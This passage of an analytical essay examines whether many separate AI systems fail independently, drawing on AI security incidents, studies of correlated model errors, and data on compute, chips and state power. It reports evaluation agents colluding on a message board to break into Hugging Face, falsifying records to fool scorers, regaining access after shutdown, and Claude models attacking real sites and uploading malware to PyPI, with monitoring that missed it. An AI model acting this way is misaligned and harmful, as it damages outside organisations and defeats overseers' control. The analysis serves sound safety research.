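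Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although their written reasoning showed that they knew it was outside their task. This is worrying because someone in a large human conspiracy is likely to report it, whereas copies of a model may all tend to go along with the plan. If 700 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a plot, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of them did.

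It is less clear that the agents acted together *because* they were copies. Most of the tens of thousands never used the message board, and those that did were not a random sample, since they were often already looking for a way to cheat. They also talked to one another constantly, which can draw people into a group's wrongdoing too. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent carried out most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. Finding out how much uniformity contributed would require running the same test with a more varied group of models.

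Centralised infrastructure played a clearer part. The shared software service linked agents that were supposed to be separate, and OpenAI had given many of them the same login details for it. If the agents had been unable to see each other's activity or leave anything for each other to find, they might still have cheated, but they could not have divided up the work.

### Who noticed first

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after a second alert, they found that agents had taken over the software service. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers handling incidents had not realised that agents were communicating with each other, and by 8 July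 agents had set up a new message board.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the attackers. The last of about 17,600 recorded actions took place on the afternoon of 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, after an alert about a different break-in on its own systems. OpenAI then found stolen Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

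The victim therefore noticed the attack about a week before the developer did, and stopped it without the developer's help. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language models to pick out real threats from a mass of routine alerts and to analyse the attackers' actions, and the analysis took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers.

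This is good evidence for part of Naam's case for spreading AI widely. If Hugging Face had depended on the commercial providers, their similar safeguards would have blocked its investigation. But attackers can download such models too, and remove any safeguards. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had known about the break-in. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's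 own systems would ever have caught it.

The review also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI understand what its agents had done, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and preparing for METR's investigation revealed the fourth case. Each time, an organisation outside the developer's control supplied the information or the reason to look. A single developer with no rivals, customers or outside investigators would have had only its own monitoring, which missed all of these attacks when they happened.

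### One contractor and several developers

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that checks models for several leading developers before release. In the tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have internet access, and it attacked real computers.

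One test targeted a fictional company whose name turned out to match a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that models from several of its customers mistook the real site for part of the exercise and attacked it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the incident was separate from the Hugging Face attack. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) notes that Meta confirmed its evaluator's misconfiguration caused the incident with its model Muse Spark.

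This is a common-cause failure among competitors. Each developer had trained its own model, but they all bought the same test, which contained a mistake. Such failures are hard to spot because they are rare in any one place. Irregular puts the rate of break-ins at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and they usually happened hundreds of steps into a run. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a developer that ran 10,000 simulations would have a 63% chance of at least one break-in.

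The contractor's mistake was only part of the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions. In July, Anthropic had described its own three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September it had revised this view, because the models had dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real and had carried on with actions that could cause harm. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Developers who use the same flawed test therefore face different risks depending on the model they are testing.

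The most far-reaching of the four incidents resembled NotPetya on a much smaller scale. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library from which people install software written in the Python programming language. The program ran on 15 computers, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company it had not set out to attack. PyPI's automatic defences removed the program after about an hour. PyPI, like M.E.Doc's update servers, gave an attacker a route into many organisations at once, but its operators, unlike M.E.Doc's makers, still controlled their system and could close that route for everyone.

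### Why the damage could be repaired

None of these failures came close to a global catastrophe. In each case, people could recover because something they needed had escaped the damage, such as Maersk's server in Ghana, an earlier version of Cloudflare's file, or Hugging Face's own computers. An unrecoverable failure would have to damage such resources too, or cause harm that no backup can undo, such as a pandemic.

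The record provides little evidence about how likely an unrecoverable failure is. If one in twenty serious incidents with AI agents were unrecoverable, there would still be a 60% chance that the first ten were all recoverable. Ordinary outages are far more numerous, and people have recovered from all of them, but an AI agent, unlike an outage, might try to prevent people from fixing the problem.

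The AI agents didn't try very hard to prevent it either; their aim was to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents planned to falsify records of what they had done, their written reasoning was always about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions or work with other agents. An AI trying to keep operating would have reason to attack backups and monitoring systems first, and to spread copies of itself before anyone noticed. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot and suggested that it might be the last.

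Shutting down the models took longer than expected even though they weren't resisting. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every job using a model from the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. All of these models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. If a model had copied itself to other people's computers, OpenAI would have needed those people to find the copies and agree to delete them.

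## Experiments on whether separate systems fail independently

Using a hundred AIs limits the scope of damage only if most of them keep working when one goes wrong. In the 1980s, engineers began testing whether separately written programs fail independently, and researchers have since run similar tests on language models.

### One program, written 27 times

In the 1980s, the computers that controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs and disconnected if the two disagreed. Other designs run three or more programs and follow the majority. Both methods rely on different programmers making different mistakes.

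Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student's version passed 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

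Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs had failed independently at these rates. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, some measured the angle at one of the points but forgot that it could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37 of those same tests. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody.

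The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the result might not hold for large commercial systems. Supporters of the voting method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson published a rebuttal.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They requested programs in three programming languages from 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. When a program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, it often calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can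 be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Models from several companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a group would have failed less than one test on average.

### The hundred units again

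The groups of three failed about 34% as often as single programs (131/387). This corresponds to a beta (the share of failures with a common cause) of 0.34 in the shared-cause calculation for the hundred power grids. If each AI has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing every grid is about 0.34%.

| Number of AIs | No shared causes | 10% of failures shared | 34% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
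| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% | 0.344% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 0.34% |
| 100 | 10^-200 | 0.1% | 0.34% |

With the measured figure, a hundred AIs are still about a third as likely as one AI to lose everything, and almost all of that reduction comes from adding the second AI. Small disasters also become somewhat rarer, because failures bunch together. The chance that at least one of the hundred fails is about 49%, compared with 63% if they failed independently.

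This calculation is probably too pessimistic about large numbers of varied systems. It assumes that a shared cause affects all of them, but 27 of the 48 programs that Ron and colleagues tested never failed. If fewer than half of the available programs contain a given mistake, a large enough majority vote will usually still give the right answer, but if more than half contain it, adding voters makes a wrong answer more likely.

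Results also vary with the task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. On average, 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Using different models helped, but changing the instructions made almost no difference.

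### The same wrong answers

Exam questions allow comparisons between many more models. If two models both miss a four-option question and each picks a wrong option at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time on average. For 349 models on a harder set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with the 13% expected by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

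Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since exam writers include tempting wrong answers that people choose too. The 60% figure cannot be used as beta in the table, because it is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not measure how often one model is wrong when the other is.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right, so the study's similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

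In the programming experiment, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. They checked whether two programs failed the same test, not whether they gave the same wrong answer, and most of their models were small or fairly old. It is therefore unclear whether the most capable models of 2026 are becoming more alike. Even if they are, the risk of a joint failure could fall as they make fewer mistakes. If each AI's chance of failing fell from 1% to 0.1% while the shared portion of that risk rose from 34% to 90%, the chance of losing everything would fall from 0.34% to 0.09%.

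Similarity is a more direct problem for plans in which AIs check one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 models, and every judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

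Newer experiments have also found that voting adds little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the right answer was often outvoted. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), a vote among three models beat the best of the three in only about 10% of combinations. Beating the best model is a demanding test, since people seldom know in advance which model that will be, and a vote can still protect them from relying on a bad one.

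*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 1 would mean their errors rose and fell exactly together. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. *Odds Law* (2026) derives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) for n voters with correlation γ. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 1.3. But some correlation between forecasters may be unavoidable, because a real surprise makes all sensible forecasts wrong in the same direction.

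### Why everyone may choose the same algorithm

Organisations could reduce these shared errors by choosing different systems, but each may have a reason not to. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms can all end up worse off when they adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and one of many applicants is outstanding. Each firm's own interviewers rank her first half the time, independently of the other firm's. An algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put her first puts her near the bottom. The firms choose in random order, and the second cannot hire someone the first has taken.

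| Method | Chance that firm A hires her | Chance that firm B hires her | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own interviewers | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Firm A gains by switching to the algorithm. Firm B can then raise its chance from 32.5% to 35% by switching too, but that leaves both firms worse off than before either switched. The algorithm is better than either firm's interviewers, but when it misses her, it misses her for both firms.

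The loss in hiring may be modest. In a related model, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on this loss and concludes that it poses no grave risk to overall welfare. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and found that firms did worse when they all used the same language model than when they used different ones. Firms did best using the newest model from each of several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection, but their greater accuracy mattered more. When all the firms used one model, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose between them.

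The danger is greater when the algorithm has to detect a catastrophe. If two laboratories use independent monitors that each catch half of all dangerous AI behaviour, together the monitors will catch 75% of the dangers that both laboratories face. If both laboratories switch to the same monitor, which catches 70%, they will catch only 70% of those dangers. A laboratory that considered only its own systems would still prefer the 70% monitor.

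### Shared data and shared ancestors

Models also give similar responses when a question has no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They measured similarity using software that converts text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Responses from different models were 71–82% similar on average, depending on the pair of models. Many of the metaphors compared time to a river.

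Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the responses still compared time to a river. But they found that responses about time were unusually uniform compared with other topics. They also found that 20–32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still passed the 0.8 similarity threshold, partly because both answered the same request. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

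Coming from the same company explains only a small part of the similarity in models' exam errors. Kim and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on one set of questions and 2 points more often on the other. Total agreement beyond chance was about 30 points on the first set and 27 on the second. Shared training data may explain more of the similarity, because developers draw on much of the same public text and sometimes train on other models' answers. Outsiders can't easily test this, since most leading developers don't publish their training data.

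Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model, the model that developers start from before further training.

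The effect may also depend on how developers train the student. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. If so, developers could avoid it by using another method. Otherwise, a hundred organisations that customised the same free model could pass unwanted traits to one another by sharing data, even after removing everything that looked suspicious.

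### Mistakes and harmful aims

The correlations in exam and programming errors may be a poor guide to whether different AIs would develop harmful aims together. A model with no harmful aims can get a geometry question wrong, and a dangerous model might pass every exam. If misalignment results from an accident in one training run, models from different developers could have quite different aims even if they make the same exam mistakes. But if it results from a method that all developers use, such as rewarding models for passing automatic tests, their models might all learn to cheat even if their exam mistakes have little in common.

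The shared-cause calculation leaves out the influence AIs can have on one another. Agents that went wrong for separate reasons could still join forces, as agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. AIs with different aims might instead report one another, which would make a world of many AIs safer than the table indicates.

To measure whether separately developed models fail independently, researchers could put them in the same simulated situation, give them an opportunity to cause harm, and count how often they take it, join others or raise the alarm. Irregular accidentally came close to running such an experiment when models from three developers broke into outside organisations during its tests. But because the tests were faulty, the incidents can't show how much of the shared behaviour came from similarities between the models.

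## Measured trends in economies, AI and government

The calculations with a hundred AIs took the number of separate systems as given, but that number depends on how many companies can afford to build AI, who supplies their equipment and what governments allow. Statistics on these show that large companies, chip makers and owners of computing power have been increasing their shares. But the lead in AI has become harder to keep, and there are far more independent states than in 1945.

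### A century of growing companies

In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) found that the dominance of large companies in the United States has been growing for at least a hundred years. They digitised tables that the American tax authority has published since 1918, which group companies by size, and used them to estimate the largest companies' share. The top 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by 2018. Over the same period, the share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%.

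Manufacturing and mining became more concentrated mainly before the 1970s, and services and retail mainly afterwards. The 100 largest manufacturers held around 20% of manufacturing assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s. Recent causes such as the Internet therefore can't explain the whole trend.

The United States has roughly six million corporations, so the top 0.1% in these figures is about 6,000 companies, each with its own managers. The figures therefore do not mean that a handful of companies run the American economy. Trends tend to be weaker in studies that follow only the 20 or so largest companies.

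Economists disagree about whether market power, the ability to keep prices well above costs, rose along with concentration. In *The Rise of Market Power* (2020), De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimated that the prices charged by publicly traded American companies exceeded the cost of making one more unit by 21% in 1980 and 61% in 2016. Critics such as James Traina replied that this measure of cost omits much of what companies spend on marketing and management, and that including this spending removes most of the increase.

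Kwon and colleagues take no side, because concentration can go with either more competition or less. A supermarket chain that opens shops in a hundred towns raises national concentration but gives shoppers in each town another choice. In Kwon and colleagues' data, profits have shown no long-run trend as a share of sales. The working-paper version also reports that output grew faster in the industries where concentration rose most. One would expect this if efficient companies were expanding, but not if monopolists were holding back supply to raise prices.

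Whether large suppliers overcharge matters less for catastrophic risk, because even a cheap, efficient supplier can be a single point of failure. CrowdStrike's customers had chosen its product in a competitive market, and their computers still crashed at the same time.

### Output between countries

World output has become less concentrated in one country. At market exchange rates, the United States produced about 40% of it in 1960 and about 26% in 2024, while China's share rose from about 4% to about 17%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of all countries' shares, so it would equal 1 if one country produced everything. The United States and China together contributed about 0.16 to the index in 1960 (0.40² + 0.04²) and about 0.10 in 2024.

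The combined US and Chinese share of world output hardly changed, from 44% in 1960 to 43% in 2024. The world went from one dominant economy to two large ones, so output is still far from evenly spread. After adjusting for China's lower prices, its share is larger than that of the United States, at around 19% compared with 15%.

A large economy can pay for a large army and large data centres, so these shares are some evidence of who could take control, but little evidence of who already has it.

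### The companies that make AI chips

Advanced AI depends on a chain of suppliers, with the fewest companies near the beginning. Chip makers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet produced working chips.

Most of ASML's best machines go to a few chip makers, of which the Taiwanese company TSMC is by far the most important. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had a record 72.5% of the revenue of companies that make chips to other firms' designs, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second, with 5.9%. In early 2021, TrendForce had put TSMC's share at about 55%. The figures cover chips of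 every kind, including cheap ones for cars and televisions, and TSMC's position is stronger for the most advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, no other company can supply those in comparable numbers with as few defects.

That may be starting to change. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought products made with their newest manufacturing process, called 2-nanometre, to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But making the first chips is easier than making millions of them reliably, so this does not yet give TSMC's customers a replacement.

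There is more variety among the companies that design AI chips. Nvidia is the largest, but Google designs its own, as do Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Nvidia's share of the world total is hard to follow over time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has data on Nvidia from 2022, on Google from 2023 and on the others only from 2024, so part of any fall in Nvidia's share would come from adding its competitors to the count. (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI.)

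The change is clearer in China. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that Nvidia still had 55% of that market in 2025 but was quickly losing share. This is largely because American export controls have stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips there. Rivalry between the two governments is therefore producing a second supply chain sooner than the market alone would have.

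Outside China, AI chip manufacturing is less varied than chip design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design competing chips, but TSMC manufactures chips for all four, mostly in Taiwan. A war or severe earthquake there would interrupt the supply of all these designs at once. Existing chips would keep working, so the immediate effect would be a shortage of new computing power.

### Who owns the computing power and who uses it

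Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The data miss some owners, and the estimates rely on company accounts and analysts' reports, so the rise suggests growing concentration, but its exact size is uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the most AI computing power, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad. Epoch thinks smuggling may be significant but is unlikely to involve the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

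OpenAI and Anthropic own very few computers and rent nearly all they need from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest suppliers, as they are for cloud services in general. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers had for research, training and serving customers.

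| Developer | AI computing power in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five developers together had about 6.1 million, around 30% of a world total of some 20 million. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, select advertisements or serve other cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cautions that its estimates for individual developers are more tentative than its other data.

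No developer is far ahead of the others. The squares of their shares of the 6.1 million add up to 0.22. The sum would be 0.20 for five equal developers and 1 for a single developer.

### Seventeen changes of leader

The most capable AI model has changed often. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

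In some of those changes, a company replaced its own model, so the number of changes between developers is a better measure of competition. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 of these since GPT-4's release.

Even so, frequent changes of leader do not prove that the developers are evenly matched. Suppose two companies improve at the same speed and each releases a model every fourteen weeks, seven weeks apart. The lead will change every seven weeks, even if one company keeps a much better model for its own use, because private models don't count towards the lead. The scores are also uncertain, so some of the 17 changes may reflect measurement error. In Epoch AI's data for April 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, with a plausible range of 155.8 to 167.5, and Anthropic's best model scored 156.2, within that range.

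The index does show that no developer has secured a lasting lead so far. GPT-4 ranked first for a year, but if the first developer to get ahead could use its models to stay ahead, OpenAI's lead should have lasted longer. This is an incomplete test, because people were still doing most of the research then, and the argument for a decisive strategic advantage concerns what happens after AI takes over that work.

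The competition is also narrower than the number of changes in the lead suggests. Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. A single government could therefore regulate every developer that has held the lead since then. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

### How concentrated inputs and a contested lead fit together

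A few companies own most of the computers and one company makes most of the chips, yet no developer can stay ahead for long, partly because the owners sell computing power to several developers, including their competitors. Google supplies Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, and SpaceX has begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A cloud company makes money whichever of its customers is ahead, and a developer that one supplier refuses can try another, as long as there are several suppliers.

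Rapid growth also means that a large lead in computing power can amount to only a few months. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled in 2025, from about 0.39 million H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. SpaceXAI, in fifth place, had 0.62 million in December, little more than a third of OpenAI's total. If OpenAI's computing power grew steadily, it passed 0.62 million in about April, which put SpaceXAI roughly eight months behind. At a growth rate of 10% a year, the same difference would have taken eleven years to make up.

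A developer with fewer chips can make up part of the difference by using a better method, but only until other developers adopt it. Methods are easier to copy than chips.

Concentrated inputs restrict who can compete. A new developer would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to match even SpaceXAI, and would have to get them from the same few suppliers. The owners of the infrastructure therefore influence how many competitors there are, though competition among developers determines who leads. If two or three cloud companies kept their computers for their own laboratories instead of renting them to outside developers, OpenAI and Anthropic would soon lose most of their capacity. Contracts, profits and competition law all discourage this, but the five owners' ability to do it has grown with their share.

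### Models behind the frontier

Capable AI appears to be more widely available than the best AI. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Epoch found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier.

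The June issue of *The Epoch Brief* adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap may be larger than these scores imply. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months. Shaping Tomorrow's *Beneath the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the frontier.

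Use of these models has spread quickly. Shaping Tomorrow also reports that Chinese models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, rose from about 1.2% in October 2024 to over 45% by April 2026. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models, so the share among all AI users is probably much lower.

The delay before open models match closed ones, whether four months or eight, is short compared with the time it takes to prepare for misuse. If a closed model becomes able to help someone make a biological weapon, its developer can block such requests and watch for attempts to get around the block. If the recent gap holds, an open model of similar ability might be on thousands of private computers within a year, and nobody could block or monitor its use there. Preparing by installing air filters in a country's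 buildings would take far longer.

An October 2026 paper from RAND, an American research organisation, argues that governments focus too much on a few leading laboratories and too little on the millions of models, agents and applications behind them. It says much of these systems' power comes from being machines, which can be copied quickly and cheaply, work fast and remember a great deal, so even ordinary intelligence can achieve more in a machine than in a person. The paper also claims that the many models and agents already form a distributed superintelligence, with abilities that none of them has alone.

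The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the milder part of that claim, since the agents together probably did things that one could not have done. But those agents were running the same few models on one company's computers. A million chatbots that answer unrelated questions do not add up to one very intelligent system. RAND is still right that rules covering only the newest models leave out every model that has already spread, whether or not those models together count as a "superintelligence".

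Open weights can disperse control and increase uniformity at the same time. If many organisations switch from a dozen closed services to the same two or three free models, a count of owners will show more dispersion, but a single flaw will affect more organisations.

### From 600,000 communities to about 200 states

The longest series on political authority begins in prehistory. In *Political Expansion as an Expression of the Principle of Competitive Exclusion* (1978), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were about 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. Today there are about 200. Carneiro explained the decline with a principle from ecology, that two species that need the same resources cannot share a territory indefinitely. He argued that as populations grew and ran out of empty land, neighbouring communities fought, and the winners absorbed the losers.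 Extending the trend, he projected a single world state in around 2300.

The figure of 600,000 communities in 1000 BC is an estimate. If the world had 50 million people then, each community would have had about 80, a reasonable size for a small village. The real number of communities could easily have been half or double the estimate, but even half would be about 1,500 times the number of states today, so there is no doubt that the number has fallen.

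The date is much less secure. A fall from 600,000 independent communities to 193 at a constant rate would be a drop of about 23% each century. At that rate, the number would reach one in about the year 4000. For it to reach one by 2300, mergers would have to happen several times faster than they have on average.

Since 1945 the number of independent countries has risen instead. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193. Those figures exaggerate the increase, because defeated and neutral countries were not among the founders, and there were about 75 independent countries in the late 1940s by most counts. Most of the growth came from the end of the European empires and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. It has since almost stopped, and the newest UN member, South Sudan, joined in 2011.

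Eighty years is a short part of a process that has lasted three thousand, so this does not refute Carneiro. But one of his reasons for expecting further mergers is now weaker. States usually absorbed their neighbours by conquest, and since 1945 one state has rarely taken over the whole of another. Free trade has also let small states prosper, as the economic theory of the size of nations predicts.

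Counting states greatly understates how concentrated control over military force is, because it gives Tuvalu the same weight as the United States. The United States accounted for 37% of the world's military spending in 2024 and China for 12%, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

### Power within states

National governments have given up some of their authority to regions. *The Rise of Regional Authority* (2010), by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and Arjan Schakel, reported that between 1950 and 2006 regional authority rose in 29 of 42 countries, nearly all of them democracies, and fell in only two. They measured this with their Regional Authority Index, which scores each tier of government between the local and the national on its authority over its own population, including whether it can raise taxes and borrow, and on its influence over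 national decisions, such as whether it can block constitutional changes.

This is good evidence that central governments don't always accumulate power, but the evidence covers schools, roads and health care better than it covers emergencies. No German state or Spanish region has its own army, and the index would not show how quickly a central government could take back powers.

Power is becoming more concentrated at the top of many national governments. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks several thousand experts to rate countries on questions such as whether the courts and the legislature can restrain the executive. Its *Democracy Report 2025* found that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 more democratic, and that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies, the highest share since 1978.

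Some political scientists doubt that the decline is so large. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at objective measures, such as how often rulers lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that years of alarming news may have led experts to rate countries more harshly. But objective measures could also be slow to show a decline, because rulers can weaken courts and newspapers long before they lose or cancel an election. Each of these could explain part of the gap between the expert ratings and the objective measures.

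A country can give powers to its regions while parliament loses control over the national leader. For AI, the second trend probably matters more, because a national leader is better placed than a regional one to take over a data centre or order a company to hand over its model.

### What authority exists over AI worldwide

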